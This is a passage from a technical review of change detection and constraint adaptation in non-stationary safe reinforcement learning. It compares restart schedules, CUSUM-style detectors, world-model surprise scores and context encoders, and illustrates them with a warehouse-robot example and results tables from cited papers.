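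For bandits, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) defines $C$ by changes in the constraints alone, so changes in reward no longer weaken the guarantee. If the agent sees only the costs of its own actions, violation still grows as $\sqrt{T}+C$, but regret grows as $\sqrt{T}+C\sqrt{T}$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 10$, the corruption adds 10 to violation and 1,000 to regret. The agent must also begin by trying all its actions at random for about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, which is hard to accept if one of them is dangerous. Other recent work keeps the constraint fixed. For example, *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) lets the objective change arbitrarily but draws the costs from one fixed distribution.

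### Separate windows for costs and transitions

A single budget $B$ treats a change in costs and a change in transitions as interchangeable. Chen and Luo show that this can be wasteful when an agent has to reach a goal at the least total cost. They prove that in the worst case any learner's regret is at least of order

$$\big(B_\star |S||A| T_\star (\Delta_c + B_\star^2 \Delta_P)\big)^{1/3} K^{2/3} .$$

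$\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_P$ are the total changes in costs and transitions. $B_\star$ is the highest expected cost of reaching the goal under the best policy, from any state in any episode. $T_\star$ is the longest expected time the best policy needs from the starting state. If $B_\star$ is 10, a unit of change in transitions counts 100 times as much as a unit of change in costs.

One factor of $B_\star$ arises because a changed transition can leave the agent in a state from which the rest of the journey costs up to $B_\star$. The other factor surprised Chen and Luo, who trace it to their hardest examples, where a smaller change in transitions than in costs is enough to mislead the learner.

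Their algorithms therefore restart the two sets of estimates on separate schedules. The windows have the ratio

$$\frac{W_c}{W_P} = B_\star^{1/3} \left(\frac{\Delta_P}{\Delta_c}\right)^{2/3} .$$

If $B_\star$ is 8 and the costs and transitions change by the same total amount, the agent should keep cost data twice as long as transition data. If $B_\star$ is still 8 but the costs change 1/27 as much as the transitions, it should keep cost data 18 times as long.

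This supports monitoring costs and transitions separately in safe reinforcement learning, although the proof concerns a different problem. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm also weights the two kinds of change differently. In the version that uses forecasts and has finitely many states, the allowance for change in the constraint is $H$ times the change in transitions plus the change in safety, where $H$ is the number of steps. On a 100-step trip, a unit of change in transitions therefore widens the allowance 100 times as much as a unit of change in safety.

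Chen and Luo's separation requires knowing both totals. Their version for unknown totals updates costs and transitions together, and its bound has an extra factor of $B_\star$ on the cost term.

### Forecasting a policy's performance

Restarts discard old data, but old data can also reveal a trend. SPIN, the method of Chandak and colleagues, uses the trend to judge whether a new policy will do at least as well as an existing safe one:

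1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, by giving more weight to the actions it would have chosen.
3. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to a future episode. Use the training set to find the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound.
4. On the test set, compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the safe policy. Adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is higher.

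The wild bootstrap produces the bounds by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors many times and refitting the curve each time. The bounds reach their nominal confidence only as the number of episodes approaches infinity.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, each method adopted a policy worse than the safe one in a simulated recommendation system. The target was at most 5%. Higher speeds mean faster change.

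| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change made the data so variable that the test seldom reached the confidence level required to replace the safe policy. Under slow change, it reached that level even for policies that were worse than the safe one, so gradual drift cannot be assumed harmless. When nothing changed, SPIN's forecasting led to a smaller improvement over the safe policy, 0.62 compared with 0.85 for the simpler test.

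"Safe" here means no worse than the existing policy. To enforce a cost limit, the managers would have to forecast each policy's cost and compare it with the limit. The method also requires the earlier policies to have chosen every action with some minimum probability, so the managers can't use it to decide whether to reopen a bay that the robot was forbidden to enter.

### Restarts compared with detectors

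For a run of 10,000 trips and a budget of 8.7, Wei and colleagues' formula gives 168 frames of about 59 trips each. If the only change is the rise to 0.117, the agent waits about 30 trips on average for the next restart. A CUSUM test given both rates needs 121 steps in the bay, or about 12 trips, and a GLR test given neither needs about 30 trips. With a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 per step in the bay, CUSUM would have at most about ten false alarms over the run. The schedule therefore reacts no faster than a good detector and discards data far more often, but it can't miss a change altogether.

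Detection also has a theoretical advantage when changes are rare and large. Chen and Luo's algorithm for unknown totals builds on MASTER, the method that checks for unexpectedly poor performance. Its regret over $K$ episodes can grow as $\sqrt{LK}$, where $L$ is the number of stable periods. With two stable periods and a million episodes, this is about 1,400, compared with 10,000 for $K^{2/3}$, leaving out the other factors. The advantage is doubtful in practice, because Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that MASTER would need a very large number of episodes before its test could raise an alarm. DARLING or a CUSUM test seems a better choice.

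An unknown budget is a more basic difficulty, since few managers could say how much their warehouse will change over the next year. If they guess too low, the agent relies on old data for too long, and if they guess too high, it discards what it has learned too soon. Wei and colleagues use an outer bandit algorithm to try different budgets in blocks of $K^{5/9}$ episodes, and give a much lower score to any block that fails the safety requirement. The regret bound then grows as $K^{8/9}$ instead of $K^{4/5}$, which alone makes it 2.3 times larger at 10,000 episodes. Each bad guess then affects a block of about 167 episodes.

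Zhang (2026) proves in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that no single policy can match the best rates for every budget, even when rewards contain no noise, so some loss from not knowing the budget is unavoidable. An option that the agent has stopped trying may improve, so the agent must decide how often to check it.

The most serious safety problem is that each restart relaxes a constraint that is still valid, without any evidence that the danger has fallen. When Wei and colleagues' agent resets its safety estimates to their highest values, it treats the bay as safe until new near misses show otherwise. Ding and Lavaei's agent starts again by acting at random. If this means spending half of a trip in a bay with a risk of 0.03, the robot would average 1.55 near misses on that trip instead of 0.39. Their schedule would restart the agent at least 91 times in 10,000 trips, adding about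 106 near misses on the first trips after restarts alone.

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak et al., 2025) reduces this waste for agents without constraints. A partial restart keeps each old estimate and raises it only by the maximum change the budget allows. An adaptive restart happens only when recent rewards suggest that relearning would help. The modified algorithms cut dynamic regret by 74% in one simulated environment and 91% in another. The adaptive rule uses only total reward, so a rise in danger that left rewards unchanged would not trigger it.

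A partial restart could be adapted to protect a constraint by raising the cost estimate. If the last estimate for the bay was 0.03 and the budget allows a rise of 0.087, the managers would treat the risk as 0.117 until they had new data. Each restart would tighten the cap and prevent some deliveries. Without a camera or a small probing allowance to supply new data, the cap might never return to its old level.

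## Simulation experiments with learned models of the environment

Unlike an agent that restarts on a schedule, an agent that has learned a model of its environment can check whether its estimates are still right before discarding them. It compares the model's predictions with what follows each action, and if the predictions keep failing, the environment has probably changed. In experiments with simulated robots, mazes and video games, this method often detects abrupt changes within a few steps. The experiments mostly change the dynamics or the agent's observations, and occasionally the reward, but none includes a separate safety cost.

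### Surprise, noise and ignorance

A failed prediction can have three causes. The outcome may be due to chance, such as a near miss in a bay where the risk of one is still 0.03. The model may have had too little data about that state and action. Or the environment may have changed, which is the only cause that should raise an alarm.

An ensemble of models helps to separate them. Designers train several neural networks on different samples of the same data, and each network predicts an average outcome $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$. With $N$ networks and an overall average $\mu_*$, the combined variance is

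$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sigma_n^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (\mu_n - \mu_*)^2 .$$

The first term estimates the noise. The second measures how much the networks disagree, which is usually greater where data are scarce. Dividing each prediction error by $\sigma_*$ gives less weight to errors where the noise or disagreement is large.

Disagreement between the networks' predictions is a poor test for change on its own. If a familiar action in a familiar state starts to have a new outcome, the predictions still match, but they are all wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, therefore treats disagreement as a sign of the model's uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score.

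A detector can still raise false alarms in situations the agent rarely encountered in training. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) disabled the goal in a small grid world and tested whether a detector flagged the change. It often reacted instead to ordinary views of a doorway that the agent had rarely seen in training, and its accuracy was 0.49. After the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91. A safety constraint makes this problem worse because it minimizes the agent's experience of hazards.

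A detector needs repeated failures to rule out noise. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises an alarm when a prediction fails $n$ times in a row. This suits rules that normally always hold, such as "this key opens that door", but it would not suit near misses, because they rarely occur on consecutive steps. Even at a risk of 0.117 per step, the chance that three given steps in the bay all produce a near miss is 0.16%. CUSUM can add up evidence from near misses many steps apart.

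Prediction error also varies during normal operation. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) monitored a simulated robot arm as it picked up a ball. The error peaked at about 1.5 during the pick-up and settled at 0.4 while the arm held the ball. When they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, the error rose to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to detect this fault would have raised a false alarm during the pick-up.

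This effect can inflate a detector's published results. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, ran 15 detectors on episodes in which nothing went wrong. Eight appeared to distinguish the later part of an episode from the earlier part, but only because their scores drift during an episode. Comparing each score with normal scores from the same time step corrects for this drift. For the warehouse robot, that would mean comparing trips at the same stage.

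### MBCD

Alegre and colleagues combine an ensemble with a multivariate CUSUM test in a method called Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD). A context here is a version of the environment with its own dynamics and reward function. The agent doesn't know how many contexts there are or when they change. The method works as follows:

1. For each context found so far, train five networks to predict the next state and the reward. Their combined prediction is a normal distribution with a separate variance for each quantity.
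2. After each step, compare how well each known context $k$ and the current context $z$ predicted the outcome, and update a score for each:
$$W_k \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; W_k + \log\frac{p_k(s',r \mid s,a)}{p_z(s',r \mid s,a)}\Big).$$
3. Update one more score for the possibility that the context is new.
4. If any score passes a threshold $h$, switch to the context with the highest score. If that is the new one, start another ensemble.

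Testing begins only after a warm-up period, which lasts until the networks' disagreement has fallen.

A new context has no model yet, so MBCD compares the current model with an imaginary rival whose prediction misses every quantity by $\delta$ standard deviations. If the model predicts $m$ quantities and $e_i$ is its error on quantity $i$ in standard deviations, each step adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i^2 - m\,\delta^2\Big)$$

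to the score for a new context. One of the test environments is Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot whose model predicts 17 state variables and the reward, so $m = 18$. Alegre and colleagues set $\delta = 2$ and $h = 100$. An accurate model has squared errors that add up to 18 on average, far below the 72 of the imaginary rival, and the score usually stays at zero. If a fault puts every quantity four standard deviations from its prediction, the score rises by 108 and the alarm comes after a single step.

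The same arithmetic makes MBCD insensitive to a change in only one quantity. On average, the score rises only if that quantity moves by more than about 7.3 standard deviations.

In the Half-Cheetah experiments, the researchers introduced a headwind, made a joint fail, or changed the target speed, which affects only the reward. In a second environment, a particle navigated a maze whose walls or goal moved. The plotted scores for Half-Cheetah cross the threshold "only a few steps" after a change. When contexts changed every 25 steps, MBCD earned nearly as much reward as an agent that knew of each change immediately and already had the best policy for it, which would be hard to do with long detection delays.

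The wind was the one exception. MBCD never created a separate model for it and used the default context's model in both conditions. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly altered the transitions and that one policy worked well with or without it. That is a good reason to ignore a change when the aim is reward, but a small change in dynamics could still matter for safety, for example if it lengthened the robot's stopping distance near people.

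The paper does not give a table of delays or false alarms. Its other comparisons are with agents that have no change detector: one uses a single model throughout, one has no model, and two adapt continuously after pre-training. MBCD's higher rewards are therefore weak evidence of how often its alarms are correct. The nominal false-alarm rate at $h = 100$ is about $10^{-43}$, but it is calculated on the assumption that the model's distributions are exactly right. If the networks' predicted standard deviations are less than half the true values for every quantity, the score for a new context rises on average even when nothing has changed.

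### Surprise in larger world models

Recent experiments use world models, networks that compress an agent's observations and predict how they will develop. The best-known family, Dreamer, trains the agent largely on experience generated by its world model, so a detector can reuse predictions the agent already makes.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) runs CUSUM on the prediction loss of DreamerV3 while the agent is still learning. The loss is recorded every 100 frames. Because it falls during learning, Yang compares each value with the average of the last 100 values. After gravity doubled in a simulated walking task, the alarm came within 200 to 1,000 frames in three runs, with no false alarm before the change. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so they provide limited evidence about false alarms.

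The moving average also hides gradual change. By a rough calculation, if the loss rises by less than about 1% of its standard deviation per value, it adds nothing to the CUSUM score on average, no matter how high it eventually gets.

Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid setting a threshold by hand. Their "KL bound" measures how much the current image changes the world model's estimate of the present state, and compares this with the change when the model's memory of the episode is blank. Memory should normally make the change smaller. The detector raises an alarm if memory no longer reduces the change enough.

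The experiments compare the KL bound with RIQN, an earlier method that runs CUSUM on the prediction errors of an ensemble. The table gives the average detection delay in steps and the AUC, which is the probability that a changed step gets a higher score than a normal one (0.5 is chance).

| Change | KL bound: delay | AUC | RIQN: delay | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
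| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Grid world: lava appears | 0.11 | 0.732 | 0.01 or less | 0.760 |
| Cartpole: lower damping | 20.2 | 0.784 | 5.33 | 0.543 |
| Quadruped: lower damping | 89.8 | 0.512 | 94.3 | 0.426 |
| Walker: higher friction | 5.93 | 0.99 or more | 13.6 | 0.722 |

RIQN's short delay on Cartpole is misleading because its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%. A detector that raises so many false alarms will often raise one soon after a change by chance. The KL bound's false-positive rate was 1% or less in every environment. Neither method reliably detected lower damping in the Quadruped's joints. The lava is the closest of these changes to a new hazard, but the agent can see it, whereas a second crew in the loading bay might be invisible to the warehouse robot.

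More complicated scores don't necessarily work better. Mittag and colleagues' detector compares a model that predicts forwards in time with one that predicts backwards. It had the highest average AUC of the 15 detectors across six environments, 0.958, but a version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. Averaging the score over 20 steps instead of one added 0.040 to the AUC in one test, more than any other component. At a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps, the full detector also flags 12.8% of normal ones. That would be 128 flags in a normal episode of 1,000 steps, too many to revise a constraint after each one.

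Domberg and Schildbach come closest to separating the components by tracking observation and reward errors separately. They point out that averaging over all observations can hide a local fault, and that an error shows only that something unexpected happened, not that it is dangerous. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the observation error rose sharply but the reward error fell slightly.

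Their reward error also doesn't isolate changes in the reward function, because they compare actual rewards with a forecast made up to 16 steps earlier. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walker fell over and the reward error rose, although the reward function was the same. The error in a cost forecast made this way would not distinguish a changed cost function from changed dynamics.

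### Detectors without a transition model

Learning an accurate model can be difficult, and some detectors do not use one. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* treats each episode as a string of symbols, one for each state the agent visits. It computes the distance between two strings as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and also uses nine similar measures. If the average distance differs significantly between two sets of episodes, the method reports drift.

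The first experiment used a 25-square maze, 1,000 episodes for each condition, and four levels of random change to the transition probabilities. Testing each level with one deterministic and one random policy gave eight cases of drift. Three of the ten measures detected all eight, and the worst detected five. None raised a false alarm in ten comparisons without drift.

The second experiment used CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. Gravity or the length of the pole changed in 14 small steps. Two measures detected all 14 changes without a false alarm, while the ordinary edit distance detected eight. But the experimenters trained a new agent for each setting, so the behaviour changed along with the physics. Two agents trained separately might take different paths even in the same environment, so a fair control would retrain the agent without changing anything else.

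The method compares complete batches of episodes, so the experiments do not measure detection delay. They also keep the reward fixed. Because the strings contain only states, a change in cost alone would not change the distances until the agent changed its behaviour.

Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test at the Politecnico di Milano that monitors total reward while the agent keeps learning. A simple comparison of rewards would confuse learning with a change in the environment. Their test instead compares two batches of episodes collected ten learning rounds apart:

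1. Choose a reference policy close to the two policies that collected the batches.
2. Reweight each batch to estimate what the reference policy would have earned at the time.
3. Test whether the two estimates differ, with a 5% chance of a false positive.
4. Add 1 to a CUSUM score if they do and subtract 1 if they don't, but never let it fall below zero. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 3.

They tried the test on Pendulum, where the agent balances a pendulum upright, and Mountain Car, where it drives out of a valley. In both, a growing offset distorted the velocity. The test detected every change without false alarms in 50 runs of each setting, with average delays between 3.74 and 4.76 rounds. A round contains 100 episodes, so even the shortest average delay is about 75,000 steps in Pendulum. The absence of false alarms is unsurprising. If each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false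 positive, the score takes about 8,000 tests on average to reach 3 by chance. Fifty runs with 20 tests before each change would therefore produce only about 0.1 false alarms on average.

The managers could apply the same reweighting to near misses, which would rule out the robot's own learning as the cause of a rise in cost. The reweighting would still not distinguish a blocked aisle from a more dangerous bay, and Canonaco and colleagues leave identifying the type of change to future work.

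### Adding a separate test for cost

The simplest way to extend MBCD to safety would be to add the cost as one more predicted quantity. The warehouse example shows why this could fail badly. Suppose the robot's model predicts 18 other quantities accurately, plus the cost, with $\delta = 2$ and $h = 100$ as before, and that the networks have learned the correct average and variance of the cost in each area.

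In the bay, the standard deviation of the cost is 0.17, so a near miss is 5.7 standard deviations from the predicted cost and contributes a squared error of 32. The other quantities contribute 18 on average, for a total of 50, well below the 76 needed to raise the score for a new context. Near misses in the bay would therefore never trigger the alarm, however frequent they became. On the open floor, where near misses are much rarer, a single one is 32 standard deviations from the predicted cost. It adds about 470 to the score and triggers the alarm at once, so the detector would raise a false alarm about every 1,000 steps there.

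Part of the problem is the normal distribution, which is a very poor fit for a cost of 0 or 1. But the joint score would be a problem even with the right distribution. Suppose MBCD has learned a second context in which the bay's risk is 0.117. When that context returns, near misses add an average of 0.076 to its score per step in the bay. If the second model had less training data and its worse predictions of the robot's movement subtract 0.1 per step, the total falls and MBCD never raises an alarm.

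The reverse can also happen if a worn wheel improves the second model's movement predictions by 0.15 per step. The score then rises by 0.10 per step, although the risk is still 0.03. After about 92 steps, the score passes 9.21, the CUSUM threshold used in the bay, and the managers might tighten the cap in response.

The remedy is to give the cost its own predictor and its own test. MBCD's predictions have a separate variance for each quantity, so its log-likelihood is already a sum of separate terms, and a designer can easily take the cost out. The predictor should estimate the probability of a near miss, $\hat c(s,a)$, from the state and action that actually occurred, not from a forecast made several steps earlier. To test whether the risk has multiplied by a factor $\rho$, a CUSUM score would add

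$$\log \rho \;\text{ after a near miss}, \qquad \log\frac{1-\rho\,\hat c(s,a)}{1-\hat c(s,a)} \;\text{ after a safe step.}$$

With $\rho = 2$, a near miss adds 0.693 to the score wherever it happens. A safe step subtracts 0.031 in the bay and 0.001 on the floor, because safe steps in a dangerous place are stronger evidence against a rise. The score can combine data from every place the robot visits, even if the robot rarely returns to exactly the same position.

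The managers still need a separate score for each area, because a fall in risk in the bay can hide a rise on the floor. They also need to keep the predictor fixed during the test, because a predictor that kept learning would gradually adopt the new risk as its baseline. Where the cost predictors in an ensemble disagree, the managers should collect more data before they interpret an alarm as a change.

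This design is based on the arithmetic, and no experiment with the detectors above has tested it. Coursey and colleagues include safety costs, but they tell the agent when each task begins. The closest evidence is MBCD's response to a new target speed, which changed only the reward. In that simulation, the reward depends almost entirely on the robot's speed and effort, so a new target affects it at nearly every step and provides far more information than near misses do.

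A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Experimenters could take a simulated robot with a rare safety cost and change only the cost, only the dynamics, both, or neither. They could run a joint detector and a separate cost detector on the same data and count how often each one falsely reported a cost change or missed a real one.

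## Simulation experiments with inferred context in safe reinforcement learning

An agent can adapt to a changed environment without raising an alarm by estimating the context, an unobserved variable that summarises the current version of the environment. An encoder, usually a neural network, estimates the context from recent experience, and the policy or a safety filter takes the estimate as an extra input. MBCD chooses from a list of separate contexts, but most of the methods below represent the context as a continuous vector.

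A method without an alarm has no threshold to set, but it also has no false-alarm rate to control. Suppose the loading bay has two possible contexts, with a risk of 0.03 or 0.117 near misses per step, and both are equally likely at first. After 20 steps in the bay without a near miss, the probability that the bay is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.883^{20}}{0.883^{20} + 0.97^{20}} \approx 0.13 .$$

If the encoder outputs only the more probable context, a constraint that depends on this output will relax at this point. At a loss ratio of 99, the managers should wait until the probability of danger falls below 0.01, which takes 49 safe steps. They therefore need to know how uncertain the estimate is. Several of the methods below measure uncertainty, but mostly about the dynamics.

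### Contexts that describe the dynamics

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, developed CASRL for robots whose dynamics may change at the start of each episode. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, train a model of the normal dynamics in a simulator.
2. During each episode, give an encoder every transition so far, meaning each state, action and next state. A second model uses the result to predict how the current dynamics differ from normal.
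3. Sample possible sequences of actions. Simulate each one with both models together, and again with the normal model alone.
4. Penalise sequences that leave a set of safe states in either simulation. Choose the sequence with the best average over its worst outcomes, carry out its first action, and plan again.

The designers specify a fixed set of safe states in advance. In one test, a moving cart had to swing a pole upright while keeping it within a permitted range of angles. The pole's length and the masses of the cart and pole varied between a third and five-thirds of their normal values. In the other test, a robot arm had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moved at speeds that varied between episodes.

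Over ten random seeds, CASRL earned more reward and violated the constraints less often than MAML, which adapts by retraining its model on the latest data. The extra check with the normal model reduced violations, especially early in training, with little loss of reward. Most remaining violations occurred when the cart and pole were far from normal, or when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

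These changes all affect where the robot or the patient will be next. If a new patient had a painful cheek, touching it would be worse than before, but the robot and the patient could move exactly as they did before. The encoder could not detect the difference, so someone would have to rewrite the set of safe states.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a simpler description of the dynamics. Their encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

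$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance. The agent recalculates the weights $b_i$ from recent transitions by least squares, without retraining any network. As a simplified example, suppose one function predicts that the warehouse robot will stop in 0.34 metres, as on a dry floor, and another predicts 1.02 metres, as on a wet one. If weights of 0.5 each fit the recent data best, the combined prediction is 0.68 metres.

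The policy takes the weights as input. A shield then predicts where each candidate action would lead and rejects actions that would come too close to an unsafe state. It uses conformal prediction to set its safety margin from the sizes of past prediction errors. With 99 comparable past errors, for example, it uses the 95th smallest as the margin to cover the next error with 95% probability. The method also has a version for errors that change over time. Kwon and colleagues report that their method had fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with in simulations with hidden changes in dynamics, including values outside the training range.

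This approach suits constraints that become obsolete while the cost stays the same, such as a following distance on a slippery floor. But its cost function is fixed, and its safety margin depends only on errors in predicting states. If a second crew made the bay more dangerous without affecting how the robot moved, the predictions would be as accurate as before, so the margin would not widen.

### Forecasting the next context

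Three methods by Tomashevskiy also forecast how the context will change. The experiments for all three use a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise vary.

FC-Goal, from Tomashevskiy's paper on forecasting constraints, estimates the context from transitions at the start of each episode and predicts it for at least the next ten episodes. A separate model then makes a low estimate of the car's future clearance, which is its distance from other vehicles minus the safe distance at its speed. A filter accepts only actions that keep this estimate above a margin under the plausible contexts it checks. If it finds no such action, the car takes a cautious one, such as braking in its lane.

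The table shows collision rates (%) for two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with and without FC-Goal, averaged over three seeds. The first column is the probability that the context stays the same from one episode to the next.

| Probability of no change | DQN alone | DQN with FC-Goal | PPO alone | PPO with FC-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.55 | 0.21 | 5.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 9.34 | 0.12 | 5.72 | 0.28 |
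| 0.85 | 9.90 | 0.74 | 10.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 18.83 | 0.20 | 16.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 19.12 | 0.95 | 16.56 | 0.20 |

When the probability of no change was 0.70, FC-Goal cut DQN's collision rate by 99%, from 0.1883 to 0.0020. But it also cut the rate by 96% when the context never changed, so much of the benefit must come from simply having a good safety filter.

Comparing the method's components gives better evidence about adaptation. At a probability of 0.70, averaged over the two algorithms, the collision rate was 17.52% without a safety mechanism, 6.72% with a fixed constraint, and 2.74% with a constraint that depended on the context. Adding forecasts lowered the rate only to 2.03%, but calibrating their uncertainty lowered it to 0.21%, so the calibration seems to have mattered more than the forecasts themselves.

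FC-Goal also reduced collisions on three road layouts that the main experiment did not use. In the summary table, the collision rate falls from 11.76% to 0.34% for the highway layout and from 14.76% to 1.88% for merging. However, the highway figures are exactly the averages of the merging results above, so the two labels are probably swapped. The rate fell from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack.

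The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. If the true context lies outside the forecast range with probability at most $\alpha$, and each clearance estimate is too high with probability at most $q$, the car keeps its margin for $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha-nq$. With $n = 10$ and both error probabilities at 5%, this lower bound is only 45%. A guarantee of 99% would require, for example, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $q = 0.0005$, and error probabilities this low are hard to verify without a lot of data.

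LILAC+, from Tomashevskiy's paper on adaptive constraints, allows the cost function to vary with the context. In the experiments, though, its detector reads traffic conditions directly from the simulator and combines them with recent safety events. Across 30 runs from ten seeds, agents averaged 165.10 violations without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. Their average rewards were 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70, respectively. Compared with fixed constraints, LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations and 8% less reward. These results suggest how much an almost perfect context detector would help, but they don't show whether an agent could infer the same information from its own experience.

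LILAC+ also converts a limit on total cost into a limit on each step. The simplest version divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. If the warehouse robot has a budget of 0.6 near misses for a trip of 100 steps, the first step may have an expected cost of at most 0.006. This rules out the bay, where the risk is 0.03. If the robot has no near misses, the limit reaches 0.03 when 20 steps remain, and the robot may then enter. The rule is much stricter than the original limit on average cost. It uses the cost for the detected context, so if the detector misses a rise in the bay's risk to 0.117, the rule will still allow the robot to enter.

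The third method, ASASC-NS, comes from *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It compares the predicted change in context with the size of change from which the agent has recovered before:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert \hat z_{t+\Delta} - \hat z_t \rVert}{C_{\text{adapt}}} .$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the estimated context, $\Delta$ is the forecast horizon, and $C_{\text{adapt}}$ is a threshold based on training runs in which violations soon returned to an acceptable level. If $\rho_t$ exceeds 1, a shield tightens its limit on predicted risk, and the learning algorithm penalises risky actions more heavily.

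Over ten seeds, the agent without protection committed violations on 6.9% of the first 1,000 steps after a context switch, compared with 4.4% for the full method. From 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch, the rates were 7.0% and 4.0%, while the shield alone had the lowest rate, 3.1%.

These figures provide little evidence about recovery from a change, because the context had a 50% chance of switching at every step. Each context lasted two steps on average, so a window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 switches. The paper acknowledges that its windows can contain further switches. The later windows also come later in training, so their lower violation rate may be partly due to additional training. A clearer test would change the context once and then keep it fixed.

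### Why transitions cannot reveal a change in cost

The encoders of CASRL, Adaptive Shielding, FC-Goal and ASASC-NS receive states, actions and next states, but not costs. Suppose the cost function changes while the dynamics and the agent's policy stay the same. Given the initial state, the probability of a sequence of transitions is

$$\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \hat z_i)\; p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

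where $\hat z_i$ depends only on earlier transitions. The cost function does not appear in this expression, so the context estimates have the same distribution before and after the change. For the encoder, the change is dormant even if every near miss is on record, because the designer has left the costs out of its input.

If the bay's risk rises to 0.117, near misses will roughly triple, but the context estimate will not reflect the increase until the robot changes its behaviour.

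An encoder of this kind can still detect changes in cost that accompany changes in dynamics. In the driving experiments, for example, the movements of other cars carry information about risk. In the warehouse, if boxes blocked an aisle whenever the second crew was working, the encoder could learn to treat a blocked aisle as a sign of danger in the bay.

Relying on such a correlation to relax a constraint is unsafe. If the company clears the boxes but the crew stays, the encoder will infer that the bay is quiet. Lifting the cap would then send the robot into a dangerous bay more often. FC-Goal's experiments could not expose this kind of error because, as Tomashevskiy acknowledges, they do not isolate which part of the context changes.

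### Higher costs under an unchanged cost function

Coursey and colleagues keep the safety rule fixed in all three benchmarks, although their problem definition lets the cost function vary. Two benchmarks use the robots that lose and regain legs, Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. In the third, a robot arm repeatedly turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, in that order. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

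The experiments compare safe reinforcement learning methods (CPO and CPPO-PID) with methods designed to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, and Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table gives averages over five seeds and all tasks. Forgetting is the loss of reward when the agent returns to an earlier task, relative to the range of rewards.

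| Method | Half-Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Robot arm: success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

No method did well on every measure. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on Half-Cheetah, but with the arm it completed only 14% of tasks. Costs with the arm also varied widely, and PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average cost. Another variant of EWC was meant to make the agent forget costly behaviour by protecting the weights associated with it less. It hardly reduced costs on Half-Cheetah and increased them with the other two robots.

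The most relevant result for detection is that costs rose after task changes even though the safety rule stayed the same. CPO began to tip the mug more often when the arm moved from the tap to the button, and this happened again the second time it reached the button task. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the agent had forgotten how to satisfy the constraint. A detector that monitored average cost might falsely report a change in the cost function both times.

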